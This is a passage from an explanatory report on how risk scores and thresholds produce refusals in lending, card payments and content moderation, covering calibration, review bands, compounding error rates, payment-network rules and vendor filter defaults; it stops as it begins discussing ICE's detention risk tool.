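# Who holds the power to refuse in systems built on risk scores

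## What turns a risk score into a refusal?

A risk score is a number from a statistical model that expresses how likely a bad outcome is. Lenders score applicants for the chance of default, which means failing to repay as agreed. Card companies score payments for fraud, landlords and employers buy scores on the people who apply to them, and online platforms score posts for the chance that they break the platform's rules. Many of these systems produce refusals, which here means any outcome that denies people what they asked for or takes away what they had, such as a declined payment, a denied loan, a removed post or a closed account. Before a score can lead to a refusal, somebody has to decide what a given number will mean for the person it describes, and that decision is usually written into software.

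A risk score leads to a refusal when a lender decides the risk is too high. If a loan applicant has a 12% predicted chance of default, a lender that charges high rates to risky borrowers may accept the application, while a more cautious lender may reject it. *CredWise* (2026) describes a research system for assessing credit risk that predicts default at 23% or above and labels anyone below 15% "low risk", which would include this applicant. The paper presents these bands as a way of organising its own output, not as regulatory or industry standards. Lenders also set their own cutoffs for commercial scores. FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, a consumer guide from the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, gives the example of one lender that offers its lowest interest rate above a score of 730 and another that asks for 760.

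### What the number means

A score of 12% can be read as a 12% chance of default only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 12 in 100 of the applicants who receive it default. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a handbook chapter for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes most scores as rankings, in text that dates from March 2007. A ranking puts people in order of risk but doesn't give a probability. To get one, a bank counts how many past borrowers at each score went bad, then corrects the estimate if its own customers behave differently. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 accounts at a certain score will go bad, but at the bank using the chart, 5 in 20 do.

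*The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) gives an example of 115 borrowers, 20 of whom default. The worst credit grade holds 10 borrowers, and 5 of them default, so a calibrated score for that grade would be 50%. A lender that refused the whole grade would avoid 5 defaults and turn away 5 people who would have repaid. It would still lend to the other 15 defaulters, most of whom are in larger, better grades.

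Lenders also have to define the bad outcome that a score predicts. According to the FDIC, banks define a "bad" account differently, though for mainstream borrowers the usual signs include payments 90 days or more late. Two lenders can therefore both estimate a 12% risk but be predicting different events.

*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) warns that random forests, a common type of model that combines many decision trees, are often poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities are systematically too high or too low. Investigators and downstream software may still treat these outputs as true likelihoods. A common fix is to pass the raw output through a fitted S-shaped curve, as *CredWise* does. This keeps people in the same order but changes their scores, which can move some of them across a cutoff that hasn't been adjusted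 to match.

### What a threshold does

A threshold is the score at which the treatment of a case changes. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and a perfectly calibrated model, which gives 600 of them a 3% risk of default, 200 a 12% risk, 100 a 20% risk and 100 a 40% risk. If all of them got loans, 18, 24, 20 and 40 people in those groups would default, 102 in total. The lender refuses everyone at or above a single threshold. It can make a false refusal, which turns away someone who would have repaid, or miss a case by approving an applicant who defaults.

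| Threshold | Refused | False refusals | Approved | Missed cases | Applicant at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 316 | 600 | 18 | Refused |
| 15% | 200 | 140 | 800 | 42 | Approved |
| 30% | 100 | 60 | 900 | 62 | Approved |

Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% doubles the number of refusals, even though the model and the scores stay the same. The 200 additional people refused all have a score of 12%. Of those 200, 24 would have defaulted and 176 would have repaid.

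*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) proves that if scores are perfectly calibrated, the rate of bad outcomes among cases below the threshold cannot exceed the threshold. Every approved applicant scores below the threshold, so their average score is below it too, and with perfect calibration that average equals the share who default. In the table, those shares are 3%, about 5% and about 7%. If scores run too low, the default rate can exceed the threshold, because the average error adds directly to the default rate.

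None of this determines which row the lender should choose. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) points out that even with a perfectly calibrated prediction, the best decision depends on what the decision-maker gains or loses from each outcome. A known formula converts those gains and losses into a threshold, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that people setting thresholds have generally not relied on it.

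The lender also observes only one of the two errors. A missed case shows up as an unpaid debt, but nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lending to refused applicants just to find out would cost too much, so model builders make assumptions about how they would have behaved, a procedure the FDIC calls reject inferencing. In the first row, a real lender could count the 18 missed cases but would have to guess at the 316 false refusals, which are known here only because the example stipulates them.

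Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, replaced a threshold of this kind in November 2025. Its underwriting software had required a single borrower to have a credit score of at least 620. For loan files created on or after 16 November, that requirement gave way to a minimum standard based on the software's own assessment of credit risk, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). Lenders must still request the credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*. A single borrower's score of 610 is therefore no longer enough on its own to make a loan ineligible, although the loan could still fail the new standard.

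### Two thresholds and three actions

A single cut-off is the simplest arrangement, and in fraud work an unusual one. Financial institutions rarely turn a fraud score into a decision that way, writes Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, which sets out the more common rule. It has a lower and an upper threshold:

- at or below the lower threshold, the software approves the case;
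- between the two, a person reviews it;
- at or above the upper threshold, the software blocks it.

The range in the middle is the review band. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) uses the same scheme for payments, except that a case exactly on the lower threshold goes to review. Each institution sets its own thresholds. Some banks also use this scheme in lending, where the FDIC's term is "cut-off bands".

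With a lower threshold of 10% and an upper one of 30%, the lender in the example approves 600 applicants, refuses 100 and sends 300, including everyone at 12%, to reviewers. The final number of refusals could be anywhere from 100 to 400, depending on the reviewers' decisions. If the lender raises the lower threshold to 15%, the review band shrinks to 100 people and the possible number of refusals falls to between 100 and 200. The thresholds therefore determine how many cases reviewers can affect.

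Deng argues that ranking cases well does not by itself justify letting software act on the ranking. In the proposed framework, software may approve or block automatically only where recent audits show that errors stay within a limit the organisation has chosen. Deng tested this on historical data with simulated audits, allowing at most 2% fraud among approved e-commerce payments and at most 5% legitimate payments among blocked ones. In one recorded period of 3,267 payments, the evidence supported automatic approval for scores up to 0.0373 but no automatic blocking. The software would have approved 2,777 payments and passed the other 490 to analysts, however high their scores.

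Deng's limits are illustrative and concern fraud, but the 5% limit would be demanding in lending. In the 1,000-applicant example, 60 of the 100 people in the riskiest group would repay, so a lender held to that limit could not automatically refuse even that group.

### The parties

Several parties contribute to a refusal based on a risk score, and their roles are separate in mortgages insured by the US Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The score supplier produces the score. Here it is the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose scorecard, TOTAL, returns either "Accept" or "Refer". The deployer, here the mortgage lender, uses the score on its own applicants. Lenders reach the scorecard through underwriting software, often from an outside vendor, so the programmers who write the decision code may work for neither HUD nor the lender. A file marked "Refer" goes to a reviewer,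 here a human underwriter. The person refused is the would-be borrower.

Formally, the lender makes the decision. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* forbids lenders to accept or deny a loan based solely on the scorecard's assessment, and under a rule in the Federal Register, lenders remain "solely responsible for the underwriting decision".

The programmers are the easiest of these parties to overlook, partly because a check on the model may not cover their code. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a non-binding text issued with two other US bank regulators, defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A line of code that declines every applicant with a score above 15% might or might not count as part of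 a model. The argument for including it is that the guidance treats harm from decisions based on a model's output as part of model risk.

### Formal and effective refusal power

Formal refusal power is the authority, under a contract, policy or law, to refuse or to reverse a refusal. Effective refusal power is the extent to which a party's choices change who ends up refused, whatever authority that party has. The distinction follows Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which separates "the right to decide" from "the effective control over decisions" in firms. The factors they examine that shape a subordinate's real authority include overload and urgency, both common in review queues.

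Suppose the lender's policy allows a senior reviewer to reverse any refusal, but the software declines everyone at or above 10% and closes the file without sending it to the reviewer. The reviewer has formal power over all 400 refusals in the first row of the table but can't use it in practice. The manager who sets the threshold may have no authority to decide an individual application, yet moving the threshold from 10% to 15% changes the outcome for 200 people. Reviewers' practical influence therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from their job descriptions.

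A score can also trigger something milder than a refusal. A bank may ask for another document, a card company may hold a payment while it checks, and a platform may show a post to fewer people. Citizens Advice's *How lenders decide whether to give you credit* tells British borrowers that a creditor may decline to lend, or may charge more, if their score is below its threshold. FICO presents modified terms as a way for lenders to approve people they would once have declined, which is a real gain for borrowers who can afford the terms. Such measures amount to refusal when they leave people unable, in practice, to get what they asked for. An applicant may be unable to obtain the extra document or pay the higher rate, a payment hold may last until the sale is over, and a post may reach so few people that the effect is close to removal.

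Referring an application to a human can have the same effect as refusing it. When HUD tightened its scorecard in March 2019, analysts said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019) that many of the loans flagged for manual underwriting would probably never get FHA backing. Leader Bank, a lender in Banker & Tradesman's *New Standards Expected to Depress FHA Mortgage Activity Among Small Lenders*, did not make manually underwritten loans. An applicant there whose file came back "Refer" would presumably have had to try another bank, although neither HUD nor the scorecard had refused the loan.

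Elsewhere, applicants referred for review could still be approved. An earlier HUD rule required manual underwriting for borrowers with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. Banker & Tradesman reports that about 90,000 of the 2 million loans made in the three years of that rule had triggered such a review. The figure does not include applicants whom an underwriter turned down, or who gave up when their bank would not take the file.

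## Who can say no to a payment, a loan or a post?

Several organisations check a card payment, a loan application or a social media post, and usually any one of them can stop it. Fewer can undo a refusal, because a company can generally reverse its own decision but not another company's. For example, an online shop can release an order that its own fraud software blocked, but it can't make the customer's bank approve the payment.

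### A card payment

Suppose a customer buys shoes online with a card. The shop is the merchant, and the bank that gave the customer the card is the issuer. A payment processor carries the merchant's request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the issuer. The merchant's bank, called the acquirer, is sometimes the same company as the processor.

| Step | Who can refuse | Who can reverse the refusal |
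|---|---|---|
| Merchant's fraud tool | Merchant | Merchant |
| Processor's screening | Processor or acquirer | The same company, though the merchant may be able to use another processor |
| Identity check | Issuer | Issuer |
| Approval of the payment | Issuer | Issuer, when the customer tries again |
| Answer in the issuer's absence | Network | Issuer, on a new attempt once its systems are back |
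| Merchant's access to the network | Network | Network |

The merchant's fraud tool often screens an order before the issuer hears of it, and if the tool rejects the order, the issuer never receives a request. If the order passes, the processor may run its own screening and decline to pass the request on. The merchant has more time than anyone else in the chain, because its staff can hold a doubtful order and review it before shipping the goods.

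In Europe, most online card payments also need strong authentication, where customers prove their identity, for instance by confirming the payment in their bank's app. There are exemptions for trusted payees, recurring payments, amounts under €30 and low-risk payments. The card issuer alone decides whether to grant one, according to *Authentification forte des paiements par carte sur internet*, a note from France's payment-security observatory, the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement. A merchant therefore can't insist on an exemption, and it loses the sale if the customer gives up on authentication.

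The card network adds a risk score meant to help the issuer decide. Visa tells cardholders that its scoring service analyses more than 500 data points at each payment and gives their bank a risk assessment. Mastercard's score runs from 001, for payments that look safe to approve, to 998. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* (2024) describes the process for payments outside its own network. The issuer requests a score, Mastercard returns one, and the issuer approves or declines the payment, reporting any decline to Mastercard.

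The network's score therefore has no formal power to refuse a payment, but it can largely determine the outcome if the issuer declines everything above a certain number. An issuer can also hand over more of the decision. When Mastercard launched the service in 2016, issuers could either feed the score into their own fraud systems or switch on a Mastercard tool with defined decline thresholds, according to Irish Tech News' *Mastercard rolls out artificial intelligence across its global network*.

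The April 2024 edition of Visa's public rulebook gives issuers 10 seconds to answer a purchase request in most of the world and 5 seconds in Europe (Visa, 2024). It also forbids them to send a "referral response", which tells the merchant to contact the bank first. An issuer that wants a person to look at a suspicious payment therefore has to either decline it and ask the customer to try again, or approve it and investigate afterwards.

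Visa and Mastercard also limit how much an issuer may refuse. Visa's rules require an issuer to evaluate each payment and bar it from refusing all payments from a particular country, sales channel or transaction type, unless there is an immediate fraud threat or another exception applies. Visa's public answers to cardholders say that a bank generally may not tell customers that their card won't work abroad. The June 2025 edition of Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* requires credit card issuers to approve at least 70% of cash machine transactions. It also caps refusals by reason, for example at 10% for insufficient funds and 4% for restricted cards.

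A declined payment comes with a code that affects what the merchant may do next. The merchant must never resubmit the card if the code is for a stolen card or a closed account. If the code is for "suspected fraud", Visa lets the merchant try again up to 15 times in 30 days. A refusal for suspected fraud is therefore provisional, and the payment may still go through if the customer phones the bank and confirms it.

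The network can also refuse a merchant altogether. Visa may permanently bar a merchant from its system "for any reasons it deems appropriate", such as fraud or too many disputed payments. Every Visa payment to that merchant then fails, even if the customer poses little risk. In Europe, the acquirer may appeal to Visa with proof that the ban is impractical or unwarranted. The rule doesn't mention appeals by the merchant or its customers.

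### When the network answers for the bank

If the issuer's systems are down or too slow, the network can approve or decline the payment itself, which is called stand-in processing. Mastercard makes this compulsory for all Mastercard-branded cards and holds the issuer liable for every payment Mastercard approves this way. The issuer sets spending limits for these periods but can't set them below Mastercard's defaults, so it has to accept some risk while its systems are down. If Mastercard detects fraud on a range of card numbers, it may decline some or all stand-in requests for those cards at its own discretion.

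Stand-in processing used to refuse payments much more often than the banks themselves did. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, which describes the machine-learning model Visa launched for stand-in decisions in October 2020, reports that issuers approved 93% of payments on average when they were available, while the older stand-in rules approved 67%. If the payments were otherwise similar, then out of every 100, stand-in processing refused at least 26 that the banks would have approved. This was partly because the rules treated all cards in the same number range alike, whatever their history, and partly because banks chose overly conservative limits.

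In February 2019, a large Canadian processor was down for eight hours, and stand-in processing declined all 600,000 payments. At the average approval rate, about 558,000 of them would have succeeded, and nobody had judged those customers to be risky.

Visa's newer model learns from each bank's past decisions to predict how that bank would respond to a payment. Visa reports that it matches the banks more than 95% of the time. The model isn't designed to predict fraud, because most declines by issuers are for other reasons, such as a low balance or a limit on card activity. Since the model also copies a bank's mistakes, the match rate doesn't show how often the bank was wrong.

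Customers usually can't tell whether their bank or the network turned them down, but companies further up the payment chain can. *Stand-in Details*, a document from the large payment processor Fiserv, lists the codes that accompany each answer to a payment request. Visa's codes include 5 for an answer from the issuer, 4 for a stand-in answer because the issuer was unavailable, and 1 for a stand-in answer because the request timed out.

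### A loan

A loan application can fail at several stages. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notices lenders send after a refusal, distinguishes these stages because the lender must give reasons from the one the applicant failed.

Lenders often apply eligibility rules first. The CFPB gives a declared bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender and being under age as examples of factors that can trigger an automatic denial. The lender's managers choose most of these rules and its software applies them, so a loan officer may be unable to override them. Only someone with authority over the policy can make an exception, and only if the rule isn't set by law.

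The application then gets a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off. The company that supplied the score can't approve the loan. If the applicant finds an error in their credit record, the credit bureau can correct it and the score may rise, but the lender still has to look at the application again.

An underwriter decides the cases in the review band, which the CFPB calls a "gray band". If the underwriter refuses one of these applications, the reasons in the notice must come from both the score and the underwriter's assessment. Some lenders also have underwriters review applications that have passed the score. The underwriter can refuse these too, and the reasons must then relate to what the underwriter reviewed. A lender can also have a person assess the application before it is scored.

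A lender may also deny an application as incomplete when it lacks enough information to decide, or it may send the applicant a notice asking for what is missing. The applicant can reverse a refusal for missing documents by supplying them before the lender's deadline. After that, the lender may require a new application.

A US mortgage lender often also has to satisfy an investor such as Fannie Mae or an insurer such as the Federal Housing Administration. Many lenders sell their loans soon after making them so they can fund new ones, and a lender that plans to sell a loan to Fannie Mae has to follow Fannie Mae's rules from the start. If Fannie Mae later learns that the loan broke those rules, it can require the lender to buy the loan back.

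An underwriter who is convinced an applicant will repay can therefore override the lender's own cut-off, if the lender's policy allows it, but not the investor's rules. The lender may still make the loan with its own money or look for another buyer. A bank with large deposits may be able to do that, while a mortgage company that depends on selling its loans may not. If Fannie Mae won't buy a loan, the mortgage company's applicant is in effect refused, even though Fannie Mae has not formally refused the applicant.

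One investor can change lending decisions at many lenders at once. When Fannie Mae dropped its fixed minimum credit score in November 2025, the change applied to loans from every lender that used its underwriting software. A lender could keep a stricter minimum, but it couldn't use a looser standard and still expect Fannie Mae to buy the loan.

### A post or a chat message

When someone uploads a picture or video, a platform may first compute a digital fingerprint of the file and check it against a list of fingerprints of known illegal material. The list may come from an outside organisation, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, which collects fingerprints of child abuse images. A match usually leads to removal without any risk score. The platform can restore a file removed by mistake, but if the fingerprint stays on a shared list, other platforms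 may still remove the file.

Posts that match nothing on the list go to a classifier, a model that scores how likely they are to break the platform's rules. The platform may remove a high-scoring post automatically. It may send a lower-scoring post to a human reviewer or demote it, which means showing it to fewer people. The reviewer can restore or remove the post, and the author can usually appeal a removal to the platform. On Facebook and Instagram, a separate Oversight Board can overturn the company's decision in the small number of cases it takes.

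Demotion is harder to contest because the author may not know about it. Approval is also less final for a post than for a payment. Most posts appear first and face further checks later, after another user complains or the classifier is updated, so a post that passed every earlier check can still be removed.

AI chat products can have a similar chain. The chat model may decline certain requests because its developer trained it to. The company may also run separate classifiers, one that checks the user's message before the model replies and another that checks the reply as the model writes it. Either can stop an answer the chat model would have given, and the model can't override them. The user may see only a short notice that the conversation can't continue.

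Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a two-stage screening system in January 2026. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a more capable one. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. Users can rephrase their message and try again, but only the company can change the classifiers or their thresholds.

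### How the errors add up

A payment, loan or post usually has to pass every check in its chain, so any one check can block it. Small error rates therefore add up. Suppose a payment has to pass four checks: the merchant's fraud tool, the processor's screening, the identity check and the issuer's approval. If each wrongly refuses 1% of good payments, and an error at one check doesn't change the chance of an error at another, about 3.9% of good payments will be refused.

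A good payment has a 99% chance of passing each check, so its chance of passing all four is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96.1%. The other 3.9% fail. In general, if the checks wrongly refuse shares f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ of good cases, the total share wrongly refused is:

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

With ten checks at 1% each, the total would be about 9.6%.

If each of four independent checks caught half of all fraud, together they would catch about 94%. A company that adds a check may therefore be right that it reduces fraud, and the increase in false refusals may look small because its own check adds only about one percentage point.

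In practice, errors are rarely independent. The merchant's tool and the issuer may both count a new delivery address as a risk, or two lenders may buy the same credit score. When checks tend to make the same mistakes, together they refuse fewer good customers than independent checks would. If all four refuse the same 1% of good customers, the total is 1%. The total reaches its maximum of 4% only if no two checks refuse the same person. The 3.9% for independent checks is therefore close to the worst case.

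But errors from a shared score are worse for the people they affect. If a good customer is wrongly refused and tries a second company with the same kinds of checks, an error from the shared score repeats, while an independent error is no more likely than it would be for any other good customer.

| How the four checks make errors | Wrongly refused at first | Still refused at the second company |
|---|---|---|
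| All independent | 394 | 16 |
| Two use the same score, the other two are independent | 297 | 104 |
| All four refuse the same people | 100 | 100 |

With independent checks, almost four times as many people fail a check, but nearly all of them succeed on the second attempt. With fully shared errors, the same 100 people fail everywhere. A company that measures only first attempts would prefer fully shared errors (the bottom row), although they leave six times as many people with no alternative.

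The total number of good cases refused also depends on whether one check is enough to refuse. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first classifier can only pass an exchange on for a closer look. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of good cases, and both must flag a case before it is refused, only 0.01% of good cases are refused. But a harmful case gets through if either check misses it. Human review of flagged cases works the same way, as long as the reviewer forms an independent view.

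### Why nobody sees the total

Each company in a payment chain sees only the payments that reach it. Out of 10,000 legitimate payments, the merchant's tool refuses 100. Of those that remain at each step, the processor refuses 99, the identity check 98 and the issuer 97. Each company can truthfully report a false refusal rate of 1%, but together they have refused 394 of the 10,000 payments.

The issuer doesn't know about orders that the merchant's tool rejected. The merchant sees that the issuer declined a payment, but often can't tell whether the customer was honest. The network sees only the requests that reach it. The customer knows the purchase failed but rarely knows which company caused it, and may buy elsewhere.

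A company can measure its own errors by auditing a random sample of cases, as Deng proposes. An issuer could audit its blocked payments this way to estimate how many were legitimate. But to find how many legitimate payments were blocked across the whole chain, the merchant, processor and issuer would have to follow the same purchases and share the results.

They would also have to agree on what to count. In the example of 1,000 loan applicants, a lender with a 30% threshold refuses 100 people, 60 of whom would have repaid, so 60% of its refusals are wrong. But 898 of the 1,000 would have repaid, so it wrongly refuses only 6.7% of good applicants. The 1% rates in the payment example are the second kind of figure. A company can choose whichever figure makes its system look better, and it isn't always clear which one a published claim about "false positives" refers to.

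### What the published figures measure

Recent public figures cover fraud much better than false declines. Fraud accounted for 0.047% of the value of transactions on French cards in 2025, the lowest rate on record, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). The rate for online card payments was 0.124%, down from 0.155% in 2024. In Greece, about one card transaction in 7,600 was fraudulent in 2025, according to central bank data in To Vima's *Card Fraud Drops in Greece in 2025, Risks Remain*.

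These rates leave out fraud that the checks stopped, but they show how much more common honest payments are than fraud that got through. At the Greek rate, a chain that wrongly refused 3.9% of good payments would turn away more than 300 of them for every fraudulent payment that got through. The 3.9% comes from the example, and the real figure could be much lower or higher.

A solid recent rate for false declines is hard to find. Visa's comparison of 93% and 67% approval is one of the few relevant figures from a network, but it dates from around 2020 and covers only periods when banks were offline. It also counts a refusal as wrong if the bank would have approved the payment, even if the payment was fraudulent. Visa's *Fraud and risk* reports that false positives are still rising while fraud has fallen for two years in a row, but this is a trend rather than a rate, and it comes from a part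 of the company that has an interest in the problem because it sells fraud tools to merchants.

For cash machine transactions and purchases with its Maestro debit cards, Mastercard treats an issuer's performance as substandard if more than 2% of transactions fail for two months in a row because the issuer was unavailable, malfunctioned or timed out. The issuer may have to pay $15,000 for a first occurrence. An issuer can therefore meet the standard even if technical faults alone cause up to 2% of these transactions to fail, almost twice the error rate assumed for each check in the example.

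French figures for card payments by phone and mail show why fraud data can't tell us what happens to honest customers when payments are restricted. The payments industry restricted the use of these payments and capped their frequency. In 2025 their total value fell by 21% while fraud fell by only 7%, so the fraud rate rose from 0.271% to 0.322%, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement. Most of the payments that disappeared must have been legitimate, since fraud was such a small part of the total. Some of those customers probably paid online instead, and others may have given up, but the totals don't show how many did each.

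## What can rules, defaults and model updates refuse on their own?

Most of the checks described so far run without anyone deciding individual cases. Someone wrote a rule or left a vendor's default in place, and the software has applied that choice to every case since. A blank email field, a server fault or a retrained model can then raise or lower the number of refusals without anyone at the company deciding to change it.

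### Knock-out rules

A knock-out rule is a coded condition that refuses a case whatever its score. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, including that it used such a rule to deny applications automatically based on immigration status, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest's process had three algorithmic stages, and its knock-out rules rejected applicants early, according to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

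The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also objected to a variable in Earnest's model, the "Cohort Default Rate", which is the average rate of loan defaults at an applicant's school. The office alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. Other parts of an application might make up for a school's high default rate, but no income or repayment record could offset the immigration rule. Earnest agreed to stop using both the variable and the rule. The settlement was an assurance of discontinuance filed in a state court, so no judge ruled on whether the allegations were true.

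The office also accused Earnest of sending inaccurate denial notices. US lenders must disclose a factor that led to an automatic denial.

A knock-out rule that has little to do with risk refuses mostly good customers. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants and a 15% threshold, a rule that excludes 5% of every risk group would refuse 50 people, 10 of whom the threshold would have refused anyway. Of the other 40, 30 have a 3% risk of default and 10 have a 12% risk, so about 38 would have repaid. About 95% of the added refusals would therefore be false, compared with 70% of those the threshold produces. The rule would still refuse all 40 if the lender raised the threshold or improved the model.

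### When an allow rule meets a block rule

Companies also write rules that let cases through, so the software needs an order of priority for cases that match both an allow rule and a block rule. Radar, the payment company Stripe's fraud tool, checks allow rules before block rules, and block rules before review rules, according to Stripe's *Rules reference*. Once a payment matches an allow rule, Radar skips the rest.

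Stripe gives the example of a shop that blocks payments above $1,000 but allows payments made within the US at a normal risk level. A $1,500 US payment with normal risk matches both rules and goes through. If the shop also allows everything under $10, a $9 payment goes through however risky it looks. The customer's bank can still decline either payment.

Rapyd, another payment company, also puts allow rules first. PayMongo instead numbers the rules and applies the first one that matches, starting from the lowest number. There, the $1,500 payment would pass or fail depending on which rule the shop had listed first, so someone reordering the list to tidy it could start refusing customers without editing any rule.

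According to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, a shop's account owner, administrators and developers can add block rules themselves if their plan includes custom rules, but the shop has to ask Stripe for the ability to create allow rules. Stripe's reason is that an allow rule overrides Stripe's risk assessment and could let fraud through. A shop can therefore make itself stricter more easily than it can make exceptions.

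A shop can also put a wrongly blocked customer on an allow list, which protects that person's future payments but doesn't retry the one that failed.

Many small businesses take payments through a larger platform. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, a platform can let sellers control Radar, Stripe's fraud-prevention tool, or it can keep or share that control. If they share it, an allow rule from either side overrides a block rule from the other. If the platform keeps control, sellers can see that a platform rule blocked a payment, but they can't see or change the rule, and they lose the sale.

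### Missing data and failed checks

Software also needs an instruction for cases it can't score. When a check isn't working, it fails open if cases still pass and fails closed if they don't.

Radar lets a payment through when its risk check fails, at least in the example in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. If an error interrupts the risk evaluation, Stripe labels the payment "unknown" risk, and the sample record shows an authorised payment. The merchant carries the risk, because Stripe holds merchants responsible for the payments they accept. An older edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes similar behaviour in the filter for AI models on its Azure cloud service. If the filter was down or too slow, the request went ahead unfiltered, and the response included an error message to alert the developer.

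OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text and images for harmful content, can return an error instead of scores, and OpenAI leaves the developer to decide what happens then. Its sample code in several programming languages stops the program, so a developer who copied it unchanged would have a check that fails closed, perhaps without having thought about it. Gateway software, which sits between an application and a model, can make the choice explicit. API7 sells a gateway with failure settings for this purpose.

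A system that fails closed refuses everyone until the fault ends. Failing open lets everyone through, which gives attackers a reason to cause the fault. The card networks' stand-in processing is a compromise that replaces the missing check with a cruder one.

Smaller gaps in the data have less obvious effects. Radar treats any comparison with a missing value as false. If a shop blocks payments from a particular email domain, the rule won't block a customer who gives no email address. Missing data can also lead to a refusal. If a shop allows all payments from customers it has marked as trusted, and a bug removes a regular customer's mark, the allow rule no longer matches and a block rule may stop the payment. A difference in capitalization can have the same effect, because the custom fields that hold these marks are case-sensitive and "True" doesn't match "true".

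Stripe also warns that some of Radar's data on past payments goes back only to 2020, so the software treats a card last used at a shop in 2019 as new. A rule against large payments from new cards could therefore refuse a returning customer. Stripe offers a function that tests whether a value is missing, so the shop can choose what happens in that case, but only if someone anticipates the gap.

### Defaults set by the vendor

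Many companies never write such rules and keep the vendor's default settings, which then determine who gets refused. These defaults differ widely across four current products, according to Stripe's and OpenAI's documentation, Microsoft's *Configure content filters* and Google's *Safety settings*.

| Product | Vendor's default | Who may change it | Is the vendor's permission needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
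| Stripe Radar | Blocks high-risk payments, normally those scoring 75 or more | The merchant, if its plan allows | Only for allow rules |
| OpenAI moderation | Flags harmful content but blocks nothing | The developer decides what a flag or score leads to | No |
| Azure content filter | Blocks content of medium or high severity | Any customer, within limits | Yes, to switch off blocking |
| Gemini API | Adjustable filters are off, and a few core harms are always blocked | The developer, for each request | No, but nobody can change the fixed blocks |

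Azure customers can choose without approval whether the filter starts blocking at low, medium or high severity. They need approval to turn the filter off or to have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" may apply for this full control, and Microsoft isn't currently accepting new ones, so most customers have no way to apply.

The names of the settings can mislead too. Choosing "Low" on Azure blocks the most content, because it catches everything from low severity upwards. But in its overview of the newer version, Microsoft labels "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive. A customer who trusted those labels and chose "Low" to get fewer refusals would get more.

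"Medium" also means different things at different companies. Azure's filter grades how severe the content is, while the Gemini API's grades how likely it is to be unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though a reader might find the second sentence worse. A developer who moved an application from one service to the other and kept the setting at medium would end up refusing different messages.

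Google has loosened its default. An older edition of its documentation gives "Block some" as the default in every category, which stops content with a medium or high probability of harm. By a later edition, Google had moved newer stable models to "Block none", and the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models is now "Off". A developer who never touched the setting could therefore have gone from automatic blocking to almost none by switching to a newer model. A vendor could as easily change a default to block more.

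Google Cloud also offers a setting that blocks nothing but still returns the scores, so developers can apply their own rules to them. Google restricts access to this setting, while anyone can choose "Off", which returns no scores. Some developers can therefore turn the filter off more easily than they can use its scores to set their own policy.

OpenAI's default is the mildest of the four on paper. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. It warns that a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, and that a chat model's polite refusal can be flagged if it mentions the harmful subject.

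Other companies can turn OpenAI's moderation flags into refusals. The gateway described in API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails* blocks whatever OpenAI flags unless the customer sets different cutoffs. If an application's operator turns on this check and keeps the default cutoffs, OpenAI in effect sets the threshold, API7's gateway blocks the flagged content, and the operator has to explain the result to users.

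Stripe is phasing out its default rule that blocks payments with a high risk score and wants merchants to choose a "risk setting" instead, such as "Maximize protection" or "Maximize revenue". Stripe's software then sets the thresholds. According to Stripe, choosing a setting permanently turns off the old rule, though merchants can still write their own rules based on the score. An option called dynamic risk thresholds blocks more payments when the software detects a wave of fraud against the merchant, then loosens the thresholds afterwards. During such a wave, a payment that would have gone through a week earlier may be blocked without anyone at the merchant or Stripe reviewing it.

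A merchant can set its own threshold for one of the main controls, which predicts fraudulent disputes. Before the merchant applies a new threshold, the software shows how it would have affected past payments.

### Removing an outcome from the software

Risk scores matter less if the software can no longer produce one of the possible outcomes. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people facing deportation, has used a risk tool since 2012 to recommend whom to detain or release. Evans and Koulish were the first to obtain its algorithm and make its method public, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the government introduced the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who were likely to flee or posed a danger.

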